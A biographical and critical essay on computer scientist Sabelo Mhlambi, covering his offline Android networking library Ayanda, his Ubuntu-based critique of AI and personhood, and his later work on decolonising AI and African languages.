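# Sabelo Mhlambi: Career and Main Works

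## Software engineer and new Harvard fellow, to 2019

Sabelo (also Sabelosethu) Mhlambi is a computer scientist who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence. Scholars cite him mostly for arguing that Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of personhood, should guide how people build and govern AI. He made this argument in a Harvard discussion paper, whose thesis the Berkman Klein Center condensed in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). The thesis is that the harms of AI, especially those of automated decision-making, are in essence violations of Ubuntu's idea that a person exists in relation to others. He also founded Bantucracy, a public interest organisation on Ubuntu ethics and technology, and Bhala, an African-language software company. Before that he worked as a software engineer, and in 2018 he took to Harvard a project to link phones without the internet.

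Explanations of Ubuntu usually start from a saying, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, which means roughly that a person is a person through other people. Mhlambi starts from the parts of the word. In the passages quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, he glosses *ubu* as "a state of being and becoming" and *ntu* as the continuous becoming of a person. On this view, personhood is incomplete at birth, and people gain and keep it through how they treat their community, though they remain free in their choices. Munyaradzi Felix Murove, of the University of KwaZulu-Natal, traces the force of Ubuntu to the priority it gives to "relational rationality". *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) treats Ubuntu as a body of moral beliefs rather than a single ethical concept. Such a broad term is easy to use vaguely, and the University of Cape Town's *Beyond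 a buzzword* (2025) complains that writers on AI ethics often credit Ubuntu with care, solidarity and harmony without showing how it would change any decision.

Two Harvard institutions matter for this part of his life. The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, at the law school, brings together scholars, lawyers, programmers and policy people who study the internet and build things for it. The Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, describes its mission as realising global justice "through theory, policy, and practice".

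### Training and early work

No reliable public source gives Mhlambi's degree or any employer before the mapping company Mapbox. He later became a fellow of TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in US congressional offices. *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* lists degrees for most of his cohort but none for him. TechCongress also credited him with "over 11 years in tech" in *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, which would mean he started around 2013.

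Most of what is on record about Mhlambi's early work comes from one interview, *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Sabelo Mhlambi*, which Emma Weil, then an intern at the Berkman Klein Center, conducted in the summer of 2018. He told Weil that his path owed less to formal education than to his upbringing. He also said that he had written an implementation of Bitcoin from scratch the previous summer, as far as a working wallet, to understand blockchains and cryptography properly.

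The Berkman Klein Center (2018) had named him that July as one of 20 incoming fellows for the academic year. He came to the Center through a chance meeting with Nathan Freitas, one of its fellows, at a conference on offline networks. Another former fellow told Mhlambi that his projects were close to the Center's interests. Freitas had founded the Guardian Project (Berkman Klein Center, *Wind is a Mozilla & National Science Foundation Grand Prize Winner*, 2018), an open-source software group that became Mhlambi's partner and paid for part of his work.

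### Phone networks without the internet

A message between two phones normally goes through a mast or a router to a company's server before reaching the recipient. If a government shuts the network down, or the sender cannot afford data, the message cannot be delivered, even to someone in the next room. In a peer-to-peer network, phones exchange data directly, without a central server, and Mhlambi wanted them to do this with the radios they already had. He worked on Android because most smartphones in Africa run it. He called the approach "low-tech", meaning that people should be able to share information privately and with as little money, effort and equipment as possible.

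The result was Ayanda, an open-source Android library, which is ready-made code that other programmers can build into their own apps. An app that includes it can look for nearby devices, pair with them and send them files. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ayanda* page lists two uses: apps that respond to people nearby, and communication where a government has censored or cut off the internet.

Each available channel had drawbacks. Mhlambi believed that an Android phone could not pair with several others at once over Bluetooth. WiFi Direct could connect several phones without a router, with one acting as the group's owner and the others joining as clients. A phone could also act as an ordinary access point and create a small local network, an option he called "WiFi legacy". In 2018 he hoped to add ultrasound as well, encoding data in sound too high for people to hear, but the Center's description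 of Ayanda mentions only WiFi Direct and Bluetooth.

Android phones vary widely in their hardware, and Mhlambi told Weil that creating reliable networks between them was "incredibly difficult". Connections failed for several reasons, and the user's experience was not always good. As far as he knew, a WiFi Direct network could hold only about eight devices.

He called a network of this size a "pod". A larger network requires a member of one pod to connect to a member of another, forming a mesh in which messages hop from phone to phone. Forty people at a meeting would need at least five pods, with some of their phones acting as bridges. A mesh is much harder to build than a link between two phones, because every phone on the route must work out where to send a message next. The simplest method is for each phone to repeat every message to all its neighbours, but this wastes battery and fills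 the airwaves. Phones can instead store routes, but these go out of date as soon as people walk off. Mhlambi thought the job needed either new mesh protocols or more research into existing ones. One idea was to use Bluetooth, WiFi and perhaps ultrasound for different tasks at different stages of a connection. Getting from simple links to stable meshes was one of his goals at Harvard.

He described Ayanda, with some hedging, as an attempt at the first open-source Android library for peer-to-peer connections. The claim depends mostly on the word "open-source", because Google already offered a similar tool called Nearby Connections. The Android Developers Blog (2017) had announced a year earlier that the tool was available to any Android device with a recent version of Google Play Services. It also moved data between nearby phones fully offline, over WiFi and two kinds of Bluetooth, and programmers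 didn't have to manage the radios themselves. But it was part of Google's closed-source software, so outside developers could use it but not inspect or change it. It is hard to establish whether Ayanda was the first open library, since university researchers were also writing Android code for such networks.

Unlike Google's tool, which encrypted its transfers, Ayanda did not encrypt messages. A phone's owner had to accept each connection request, which gave some control over who could join, but Mhlambi left encryption to "users of the library", meaning the programmers who built apps on it. He said that leaving it out kept the library from becoming too wordy, and that he had not had "enough funding or time" to add it. The first reason describes a defensible design choice, since many libraries do one job and leave the rest to others, but that choice fits poorly with a project for societies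 with a history of human rights abuse. In a mesh, strangers' phones relay the messages, so if an app's developer forgot to encrypt them, every phone on the route could read them. Weil also pointed out that if a network hides who its users are, readers cannot check who wrote what they are reading. Encryption alone would not solve this problem, and Mhlambi's answer dealt mainly with the hardware.

The library did find a use within months. The Guardian Project entered Wind, a set of tools for sharing information off the grid, in a competition run by Mozilla and the US National Science Foundation, and Wind won one of the grand prizes in September 2018. In a Guardian Project post, n8fr8 (2018) thanked "Sabelo" for advancing the group's work on nearby communications with Ayanda and said that some of the prize money would fund further work on the library.

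After that, progress was modest. The Berkman Klein Center offered Ayanda as a project in Google Summer of Code, a programme in which students work on open-source software. The goals were to fix current issues and make the library stable. Atul Nair took it on in 2019 with Mhlambi as mentor. Nair reported in *Google Summer of Code 2019, with Berkman Klein Center* that he had tested the Bluetooth functions on a range of physical phones, written automated tests for the core code, and built two demonstration apps, an offline chat and a tic-tac-toe game. Both Nair and the Center still described a mesh as something that "can be built on this", and neither reported anyone using the library in a real shutdown. Mhlambi had not dropped the project, however. His biography for a February 2021 talk at Rutgers University still listed an open-source library for offline networks among his current projects.

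### Map rendering, cheap computing and bias

Mhlambi's last job before the fellowship was at Mapbox, which drew its map images on servers with graphics chips (GPUs) that cost more to rent than ordinary processors. He built a system that moved this work to regular servers on Amazon's cloud service. By his account, this cut costs by a factor of seven with similar performance. He gave no further figures, so it is unclear how much of Mapbox's rendering the change covered.

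If map rendering could do without GPUs, he guessed, perhaps machine learning, which also uses them for speed, could too. He was trying to write a basic machine learning library that would run on a cluster of ordinary processors at a fraction of the price, though he admitted, "honestly I don't know, it's just a guess." The saving might well not carry over. A server can draw one piece of a map without waiting for the next, so the work divides easily among cheap machines. But training a large model takes enormous numbers of multiplications, and the machines must constantly pass results to one another. GPUs are very good at this kind of work. The idea was more plausible for small models.

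He cared about the price because of who it shut out. At the first Black in AI symposium, a gathering of more than 200 African and Black researchers at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, the biggest complaint about taking part in AI was the lack of access to computing resources. Mhlambi suggested that bias in AI might come partly from this barrier. If people in poorer regions cannot afford to practise machine learning, others will build the systems, knowing less about the people those systems get wrong. His evidence supports the claim that cost keeps people out, but he offered none that a wider field would produce less biased systems, which he presented as a possibility ("perhaps", "partially").

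His other plans for the Center concerned privacy in machine learning. One was federated learning, in which many devices each train a model on their own data and send only the updated weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a central point, so the raw data never leaves the device. Mhlambi pointed out that a determined attacker might still be able to work out someone's identity from the weights, so he wanted to explore homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. He also planned to use a blockchain to check that neither the weights nor the central source had been tampered with. These ideas are in tension with his other aim, because homomorphic encryption makes calculation far slower and so more expensive.

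### Zimbabwe, Ubuntu and the right not to be mapped

Mhlambi gave the interview from Zimbabwe, a day into a visit of about two weeks. His family's house had no internet, because they could not afford it, and no electricity during the day. He said this was part of why he had started looking for offline networks. Years earlier, he had noticed that people in African countries struggled to get and share information, and he had come to think that this held back development, because people can only act on what they know. Zimbabwe was preparing for its first election without Robert Mugabe, and he thought a blockchain might help protect a vote, though he did not say how.

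The other reason was Ubuntu, which he had grown up with. In 2018 he explained it as a debt that the individual owes to society, which weighs most on those with power. "Being a computer scientist, in a way, puts me in a position of power," he told Weil, adding that the best use of that power was to empower others. This idea is simpler than the one in his 2020 paper. It is about how an engineer should use a skill, and not yet about what a person is or how a machine might wrong one.

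His view of privacy was changing at the time. He had thought of it mainly as protection for the powerless, a way for citizens to organise and speak without interference from their rulers. After some months at a mapping company, he said that people could be persecuted if a company or "some power" knew where they were and which places they visited. He therefore added a right to anonymity, "to not be mapped", which he thought would matter most to members of marginalised groups. He saw no conflict between the two views, and they are connected, because dissidents who cannot move around unobserved will not be able to organise for long.

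### The Carr Center's first technology cohort

In 2019 Mhlambi added a second Harvard post, as one of 15 fellows in the first Technology and Human Rights cohort at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. The cohort was part of a new initiative under the center's faculty director, Mathias Risse. The fellows were to do their own research and contribute to monthly colloquiums, and the Carr Center would work with Berkman Klein throughout. Mhlambi's project was "Machine Learning for Development in Sub-Saharan Africa", while most of the others dealt with the risks of particular technologies or the law around them, such as content moderation, identity checks, criminal background checks and the right to an explanation of an automated decision.

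The Carr Center published the title without a description. It is closer to the plan he had described to Weil, to make machine learning cheap enough for poorer regions, than to the philosophical paper he later wrote. He also kept his first fellowship. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) listed three of the 20 people who had joined as fellows in 2018 as returning for 2019–20: Padmashree Gehl Sampath, Momin Malik and Mhlambi.

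## The Ubuntu paper and Bantucracy, 2019 to 2020

In 2018 Mhlambi had treated exclusion from AI largely as a matter of money, but in 2019 he turned to who counts as an expert. In an essay that March, he called it a myth that expertise in AI belongs to one kind of person. The Berkman Klein Center's *God in the image of white men* (2019) quotes his claim that many experts from marginalised communities were willing to lead if they had "the necessary support". He wanted their voices at the front of every step of decision-making, especially for AI that mediates human affairs.

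In August 2019, Mhlambi spoke at the world congress of IFLA, the international federation of library associations, and drew guidelines for AI from what he called "the pan-African Ubuntu philosophy", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019). His premise was that people are interconnected and need ways of cooperating to keep social harmony. As machines take over more human action, he said, society needs standards to protect its wellbeing. The 2020 paper contrasted this premise with the Western idea of the rational person.

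### The argument of the paper

The Carr Center published "From Rationality to Relationality" in its discussion paper series in 2020. Mhlambi starts by asking what the measure of a person is, and what it means for machines to show human-like abilities. According to his abstract, the traditional Western answer is rationality, and that answer "has always been marked by contradictions, exclusions, and inequality". He links it to capitalism, whose free markets he says rested on the forced markets of colonialism, and to the individualism that colonisers imposed. He also links it to racism and sexism, because Enlightenment ideas of reason shut some people out of full personhood. In a February 2021 interview with BU Today, *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, he said that Europeans used the figure of the rational European to deny that Africans and indigenous people were rational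 too, and so to justify subjugating them.

A defender of the Western view can accept this history and still argue that rationality is a sound measure of personhood, which Europeans applied dishonestly when they called rational people irrational. Mhlambi therefore has to show that rationality is the wrong measure even when people apply it fairly. He told BU Today that being a rational, thinking creature isn't enough to make someone a person, and that people with advanced science can still easily destroy each other.

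Mhlambi then makes two claims about AI. The first is that its development has depended on the Western view, so engineers set out to reproduce rationality. The second is that unequal societies produce the data from which machines learn. The abstract adds that the "perceived rationality of machines" hides how they copy patterns from those societies. A computer's score looks neutral, so people stop asking where the pattern came from. The claim about data is well supported, and a reader can accept it without any view on European philosophy. The claim about rationality is looser, because the designer of a credit score is not trying to build an artificial person, and much of machine learning finds statistical patterns without anything a philosopher would call reasoning.

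Mhlambi offers ubuntu as an alternative to rationality as the measure of personhood. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that Mhlambi treats personhood as a state that people maintain, whereas rationality is a quality that they have. This state rests on three interdependent pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Others may say *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person", of someone who harms the community by damaging a pillar. The offender is still biologically human and can regain the lost standing.

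Mhlambi therefore argues that harmful automated decisions violate relational personhood. The Berkman Klein Center adds that they also violate Ubuntu's "relational model of the universe". Wright extends the community to include the environment and whatever lives in it. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) quotes Mhlambi's claim that Ubuntu overcomes the limits of the rational measure "by linking one's personhood to the personhood of others". On this view, engineers whose systems degrade other people also damage their own standing.

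The victims' loss is less clear. If people forfeit personhood through their own conduct, the makers of an unjust algorithm lose their standing as persons, but the people it harms do not. Yet Wright also describes surveillance as stripping personhood from the people under it. One way to reconcile these statements is to separate standing, which only its holder can forfeit, from dignity, which others can injure. But then the victim suffers an injury to dignity, which human rights law already recognises, and it is harder to see what Ubuntu adds.

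Mhlambi's subtitle offers Ubuntu as a human rights framework, which raises a further problem because people normally have human rights however badly they behave. A community that can declare a member "not a person" can do so unjustly, and marginalised people are the most exposed to that. Mhlambi lets the offender regain that standing and makes dignity a pillar, but neither safeguard settles who decides whether someone counts as a person.

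Wright extends the argument to machines, suggesting that an AI system might hold personhood through its service to the community and lose it through surveillance that destroys privacy. Naidoo (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo asks what happens to relational personhood when people hold many everyday conversations with chatbots, and describes chatbots as machines that simulate human social life without sharing in it. If that is right, a chatbot cannot enter the relationships that make up personhood, and it makes more sense to judge the people who build and run it.

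### A worked example: predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where offences will happen or who is likely to commit them. If officers have patrolled one district more heavily than another, its residents will have longer records for the same behaviour. The software then sends more patrols there, they make more arrests, and the arrests go back into the data.

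In the first half of his argument, Mhlambi explains that people might trust the forecast because it comes from a calculation and so looks objective, while the history behind the records is hidden. He made a similar point to BU Today about software that recommends criminal sentences. It tends to rate African Americans, inaccurately, as more likely than white people to reoffend, which he attributed to training on the decisions of biased judges.

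The second half explains the problem, which is that the software reduces residents to data points and treats them as separate from the community. In Wright's summary, this takes away residents' dignity and weakens both the individual and the community by separating them. Wright does not work through the other two pillars, but they apply here too. Residents who expect officers to stop them because of a forecast will avoid the police even when they need help, which damages harmony. A young man with a string of minor arrests will struggle to find work, which holds back progress.

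An ordinary fairness test would catch part of this. An auditor could compare the software's error rates for Black and white residents and tell the vendor to make them equal. The software would then pass the test, but Mhlambi would still object on Ubuntu grounds, because it would still single out individuals and have them watched for things they had not done. It is harder to say what Ubuntu would put in the software's place. After a run of burglaries, some residents may want more patrols, and burglary also damages harmony and dignity. Wright's account doesn't rank the pillars, so someone would still have to choose between the residents who want patrols and those the officers would stop.

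### Data, consent and slow development

Mhlambi applies the same reasoning to companies. He uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean observing as much of human behaviour as possible in order to predict and then manipulate it. He pairs it with data colonialism, which compares these companies with Britain after the industrial revolution. Britain needed new markets, and colonisers in southern Africa created a demand for technology there in the name of progress. Companies now look for new data for their algorithms and, as Wright reports the argument, justify this "in the name of computing". In both cases outsiders impose new social relations and take most of the benefit.

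One weakness of the comparison is that a settler who took land left its owner without it, while a company that copies someone's location history leaves that person's copy intact. The University of Cape Town article on Ubuntu as a buzzword contains a better argument for the same conclusion. Data about one person affects others, companies draw knowledge from patterns across whole populations, and the use of data often reinforces inequality. One person's consent therefore cannot justify taking data that concerns many people. Some writers go on to propose a data commons, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource rather than a commodity.

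David Weinberger interviewed Mhlambi in the spring of 2020 for People + AI Research. In remarks highlighted by the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi said that Ubuntu's commitment to equity would often slow down the building of AI, because a search for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow". He thought that was fine, since the dignity of everyone the AI affects should come first.

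Unlike the three pillars, this demand concerns procedure, and an outsider could check whether a company had met it. But a clinic may be left waiting for a diagnostic tool while the talks go on, and a consensus rule lets a powerful participant block a change as easily as a weak one. A company that waits may also lose its market to one that doesn't, so slow development probably needs a rule that binds every developer.

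In the BU Today interview, Mhlambi also said that builders should reflect the values of the people who will use a system and involve the community in making it. He wanted scrutiny of who receives venture capital, wider access to AI skills, and benefits that reach the most underserved people. The points about capital and skills build on his 2018 complaint about the price of computing. He also said that when companies have to choose between people and profit, "they have to choose people". This is a moral appeal, and he did not say what would make a company follow it.

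In the paper he groups his objections into five critiques of AI and ends with a picture of an Ubuntu internet. Wright mentions both without listing the critiques or describing the internet. Later writers have taken up one of the objections, that marginalised communities are excluded from design. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* illustrates it with people's experience of products that do not work for them, talk down to them or were made without considering them. The closest evidence of what he meant by an Ubuntu internet is the Rutgers University biography from early 2021, which describes research into indigenous ethics as a framework for "a more humane and equitable internet" and lists web platforms for decentralising data among his projects. Such platforms would fit with his years of work connecting phones without a central server, but it is a guess that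 they are what he had in mind.

### Bantucracy

By about 2020, Mhlambi's biographies also introduced him as the founder of Bantucracy, but they describe it differently. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Sabelo Mhlambi* calls it a public interest organisation, while BU Today called it "a technology and technology policy company". Stanford PACS's *Sabelo Mhlambi* lists him as "a founder", so there may have been others, and gives his focus as African indigenous philosophy in AI policy and the production of ethical AI in sub-Saharan Africa.

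No public source gives Bantucracy's founding date, legal form, staff or funding, and none documents a Bantucracy report, product or client. A later profile, the Berkman Klein Center's *Sabelo Mhlambi*, presents him as the founder of Bhala and does not mention Bantucracy. Bantucracy may have done unpublished work, but the evidence suggests it was mainly a name under which Mhlambi presented his ideas.

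The Stavros Niarchos Foundation says that Mhlambi's work "has been used to advise African governments on Ethical AI policy". The later Berkman Klein profile uses the same words, which suggests that both copied one biography. Neither names a government, a date or a document, and both credit his work in general, not Bantucracy. Nothing on record supports the claim, though it may well be true, since advice to officials often leaves no public trace.

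### Ubuntu in African AI policy

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda and found very little Ubuntu in them. The drafters in Mauritius used Western initiatives as their benchmark. Egypt later added a charter that interprets the guidelines of bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ghana planned to review and circulate guidelines from the same two bodies. Rwanda promised ethical guidelines of its own but had not published them when Yilma wrote. Benin came closest, with a list of concepts that includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity, but its strategy never mentions Ubuntu.

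At the continental level, the African Union's July 2024 strategy does name Ubuntu, as a value that future ethics guidelines should "respect". Yilma complains, fairly, that it is unclear what respecting it would involve. But the strategy's mention of Ubuntu contradicts Yilma's own conclusion that Benin is the only exception among the national and continental initiatives.

The sample also limits the survey's conclusions. Yilma chose these five because no other African country had published a national strategy in English, and none of them is on the southern African mainland, where Ubuntu has its strongest roots. The 2021 blueprint from Smart Africa, another continental initiative, is a better test because South Africa led the work, but Yilma found no trace of Ubuntu there either. Even so, absence from policy documents is weak evidence against Ubuntu as an ethic. Yilma suggests that ministries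 of digital affairs led much of the drafting and may have given ethics little attention.

Yilma also denies that Ubuntu is common to all of Africa. Philosophers who write about "African ethics" usually leave out the Arab north, and Yilma doubts that Ubuntu is well established even in the south. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned it, but the current one does not. Research on the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the commission made no conscious attempt to use Ubuntu, and Yilma also points to xenophobic attacks on African migrant workers. The attacks are the weakest part of this case, because people often fail to live up to an ethic they sincerely hold.

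According to Yilma, Mhlambi acknowledges in the 2020 paper that Ubuntu is salient only in southern Africa. If so, this was a narrower claim than in his 2019 talk, which presented Ubuntu as a "pan-African" philosophy. He returned to a broader view in 2021, when he told BU Today that many African ethnicities had developed it over thousands of years. Segun's *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* supports a position between the two. He finds two values, relationality and a moral idea of personhood, in "nearly all versions of sub-Saharan African ethics" in the literature. That would make Mhlambi's main idea common south of the Sahara, even where people don't use the word. His argument doesn't depend on Ubuntu being pan-African, because a philosophy from one region can still be right about what a person is.

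### The charge of vagueness

Yilma's more serious objection is that Ubuntu is too vague to build into technology. Writers explain it through words such as solidarity, harmony and consensus, which are broad themselves and not especially African. They call it an ideology, a worldview, a doctrine and an ethic. Its most familiar formula, that a person is a person through others, became the standard description only in the early 1990s. Value-sensitive design, a method engineers have for building values into technology, works only when the values are clear enough to turn into features, and Yilma cannot see how a developer would do that with Ubuntu.

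Mhlambi goes beyond the familiar saying by naming three pillars, explaining how a person loses and regains standing, and identifying automated decision-making as the main source of harm. Yilma cites the paper but does not discuss the pillars. The pillars would resolve only part of the objection, because "social harmony" is no easier to program than "solidarity", and the policing example reached no conclusion where two pillars conflicted.

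Other defenders have tried to be more exact. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) borrows a rule from clinical ethics that permits breaching an ethical principle if doing so is more likely than not to "enhance communal relationships". This rule gives an answer in a dilemma, but the answer is sometimes worrying. It seems to allow the police to watch a few unpopular families if most residents of the district would get on better as a result. Mhlambi's pillar of dignity could rule this out, provided that dignity outranks harmony.

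Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, give Ubuntu a more modest role. They would keep the principles that AI guidelines already share, such as transparency and fairness, and use Ubuntu to guide the virtues, procedures and consequences involved in applying them. They also report that a United Nations workshop in Ghana, which Gwagwa attended, called on African countries to define and refine their own values so that regulation could reflect them. To call for this is to concede much of Yilma's point, and Yilma ends with a similar call for African institutions to work out principles and say how they apply to AI.

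*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* shows what more specific guidance might look like. It draws on Ubuntu to call for representative datasets and for communities to have a say in how a language model represents their languages. Developers can act on these demands, although one could also derive them from ordinary democratic principles.

The University of Cape Town article's complaint about buzzwords suggests testing Ubuntu by whether it changes our judgment of a technology, which is fairer than asking whether a developer can turn it into code. Mhlambi passes this test on surveillance, because he identifies a wrong that neither individual consent nor equal error rates would remove. He does less well on procedure, where his clearest guidance is to go slowly and include everyone.

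The same article praises work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who read Ubuntu through African feminism and warn that patriarchal interpretations of it can keep women marginalised. Their warning applies to the pillar of social harmony, because a woman who challenges the men in charge of her community disturbs its harmony. Under Mhlambi's scheme, those men could answer that she is the one who has stopped being a person.

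## Stanford and the case for decolonising AI, 2021 to 2023

In January 2021 Mhlambi became a practitioner fellow at Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab. Stanford PACS's *DCSL Names Practitioner Fellows 2021-22* (2021) announced 14 leaders from the social sector, whose projects aimed to protect civil society groups and advance racial justice. His Stanford profile lists his project as "Strengthening Ethics AI Frameworks, AI Policy and Digital Infrastructure in Sub-Saharan Africa". By his own account he worked mainly on African languages, though the title suggests policy work. His public talks dealt with the power of foreign technology companies.

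### Political freedom without economic freedom

On 26 January 2022 Mhlambi gave an online seminar called "Decolonizing AI" for HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. People in the decolonial AI movement examine who holds power over AI and whose ways of thinking it carries, in light of colonial history. The announcement, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Sabelosethu Mhlambi* (2022), asked whether this approach could also address wider problems of economic power.

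Mhlambi began his answer with African independence. Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, reports that Mhlambi drew on Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who wrote that his country had won political but not economic independence. He also cited Joshua Nkomo, known as "Father Zimbabwe", who thought political freedom incomplete without economic freedom. Mhlambi added that any human rights framework is also incomplete without economic freedom. This emphasis was new, since in his 2020 paper he had offered Ubuntu as such a framework but had written more about personhood than about ownership.

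He explained the mechanism in an interview that March, Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022). After independence, he said, foreign companies kept extracting Africa's resources and sold the finished goods back to Africans, who were left with unskilled work. Companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Google now use data as the raw material for their products, and people come to depend on these products so heavily that they can hardly decide their own future. He called this "corporate neocolonialism" in the seminar.

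For the same reason, Mhlambi rejected the common proposal to fix harmful AI by collecting better data. Even a large and precise dataset records society as it is, he argued, and someone still decides what to collect and how to use it. Before any data is collected, engineers choose a problem and investors choose which systems to fund. If the engineers all trained in the West and the investors all work in Silicon Valley, people elsewhere will live with systems they were not consulted about.

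He concluded that more data "doesn't solve anything", which goes too far. In the same interview he praised Masakhane, a group of African researchers who build tools for African languages, and those tools need a great deal of new data. His argument supports the narrower claim that better data will not help much unless the people it describes have a say in what gets built.

Mhlambi tested a project by asking how it empowers communities and how it takes power away from them. Projects often do both, and the test does not show how to weigh one against the other. For example, a free translation app from a foreign company lets people read more than they could before, but gives them no control over how it represents their language.

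Mhlambi singled out AI among digital technologies because it adds scale and automation to the apparent rationality he had criticised in 2020. People once looked to oracles for the truth, he said, and Europeans later justified their conquests by religion and then by reason. An employer or a lender can now point to a computer's decision in much the same way, and so avoid responsibility for it.

Mhlambi also thought the harm would spread beyond Africa. Following the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, he treated colonial injustice as a prototype for the oppression of everyone. His example was fingerprinting, which he said originated in South Africa as a way to monitor Black people and eventually led to eugenics and Nazi Germany. That history is wrong, because British officials in Bengal were taking prints in the 1850s, and Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" before he published his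 work on fingerprints. But Bengal was also under colonial rule, and South Africa adopted fingerprinting early and used it heavily, so the corrected history still supports his point that governments try out such tools on colonized people.

In the interview he also gave a different account of what drove colonialism. In 2020 he had given a large role to the Western idea of the rational person, but now he said that colonisation was a financial decision and that racism arose afterwards to excuse the greed. If that is right, a better philosophy of personhood would change little while companies kept the same incentives. He accordingly raised drastic remedies, asking whether to break up the corporations, change the whole economic system, or even cut Africa off from big outside companies so that it could build its own. He didn't choose between them or say what people would lose along with the services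 they already use.

### The Manyfesto and the meaning of "decolonising"

The seminar built on the AI Decolonial Manyfesto, a statement that Mhlambi had drafted with other scholars. It calls for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". The spelling "Manyfesto" reflects its central idea, which Mhlambi described as many worlds existing in one. The statement is meant to accommodate a wide range of views, without requiring societies to agree on what AI is for. Radical AI interviewed Raziye Buse Çetin, an AI policy researcher who came to the subject through postcolonial studies and feminism, for *What is Decolonial AI?*, a podcast episode about the statement's release.

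Mhlambi saw that such breadth could make the movement lose its core meaning. Nkrumah and Nkomo cared about who controlled the economy, while Latin American writers on "coloniality" care more about whose ways of knowing and seeing the world prevail. In Wright's account, he replied that these views can coexist because nobody needs a universal system. He tied this to Ubuntu by saying that "my worldview is always incomplete", so each society has something to learn from the others.

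This works for worldviews but less well for decisions. A government cannot both exclude Google and sign a contract with it, however many perspectives it respects. Companies may also adopt the language of decolonisation without giving anything up. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* quotes the scholar Rachel Adams's warning that decoloniality could become "another rationality that justifies and legitimates AI". Mhlambi's economic argument gives some protection against this, since a company can publish a statement of values far more easily than it can hand over ownership.

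In Global Voices' *What does decolonising AI really mean?* (2025), the artist Ameera Kawash suggests that decolonising AI may be "inherently unworkable", because decolonial practice needs slow, careful, curated work and machine learning depends on scale. Mhlambi had also named scale as a source of AI's power. As a partial answer, Kawash proposes that universities and cultural centres help create the training data, but this would not address Mhlambi's complaint about investors.

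### Language as a colonial inheritance

In March 2022 the Stanford lab and Tierra Común, a mainly Latin American network that studies data colonialism, held an online discussion on language and technology. The booklet *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues, 2023) is the edited transcript, and Mhlambi is one of its six authors.

Mhlambi said the missionaries who brought a Latin alphabet to southern Africa in the 1800s wanted to print bibles cheaply and convert people quickly, and did not design the alphabet around the languages. He cited eye-tracking research in which a paragraph of isiXhosa took more than twice as long to read as one in English, and blamed the script. The letters themselves may not be the cause. IsiXhosa and isiZulu build long words from many small parts, and their spelling joins those parts together. Sesotho, a related language,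 uses the same alphabet but writes many of the parts separately. Many readers also get more practice in English at school.

He saw the same loss of control in modern software. Google had translated the Zulu phrase *umuntu wabantu*, "a person of the people", as "a man of the people", although nothing in the Zulu refers to a man. The likely cause is that "a man of the people" is a stock phrase in English, so a system that learns from English text will tend to produce it. This fits his argument, because English habits can end up in a Zulu speaker's sentence without anyone at Google intending it.

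More Zulu text might correct the error, but Mhlambi also warned that the more people reveal about their languages, the better companies can surveil them. He did not resolve this dilemma, but he had started making a phone keyboard for African languages, with word prediction and spelling correction, because most Africans reach the internet through a phone and use the phone through its keyboard. But a keyboard can record everything its user types, so local ownership alone would not remove the risk of surveillance.

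Another speaker, the Kenyan digital rights advocate Nanjala Nyabola, argued that treating language as a technical problem leaves people behind. Kenyans had to apply online for passports and driving licences, yet none of the government websites was in Kiswahili. Many people had to pay a cybercafe attendant to fill in the forms, and a better keyboard would not have helped them. Nyabola also described how the government in 2019 told everyone over the age of six to register for a digital ID within 30 days or lose access to documents such as passports. This case is difficult for Mhlambi's account of power because the pressure came from an African state, not a foreign monopoly.

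### The 2023 paper on autonomy

Mhlambi returned to philosophy in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), written with Simona Tiribelli, an ethicist at the University of Macerata in Italy. The paper argues that a popular principle in AI ethics is flawed. The university's record credits only Tiribelli, but later papers, such as *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), cite both authors and give the journal as *Topoi*.

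Many AI guidelines promise to respect people's autonomy in order to protect them from harm. According to Mhlambi and Tiribelli, these guidelines use a mainly liberal notion of autonomy as "rational self-determination", in which a person reasons about what to do and acts without interference. In practice, a company can usually satisfy this notion by informing its users, asking for their consent and not deceiving them. Mhlambi and Tiribelli object that it leaves out many of the ways AI can violate autonomy, as well as a wider range of harms that come from the legacy of colonisation and fall mostly on people who are already marginalised.

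They propose relational autonomy instead, drawing on both moral philosophy and Ubuntu. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* compares it with two other accounts of autonomy. One treats autonomy as agency, the ability to act on one's own beliefs and reasons, and the other as authenticity, which requires choices to match a person's real values. On the relational view, people's ability to govern themselves also depends heavily on their relationships, their culture and the institutions around them. People still direct their own lives, but they can do so only under certain conditions.

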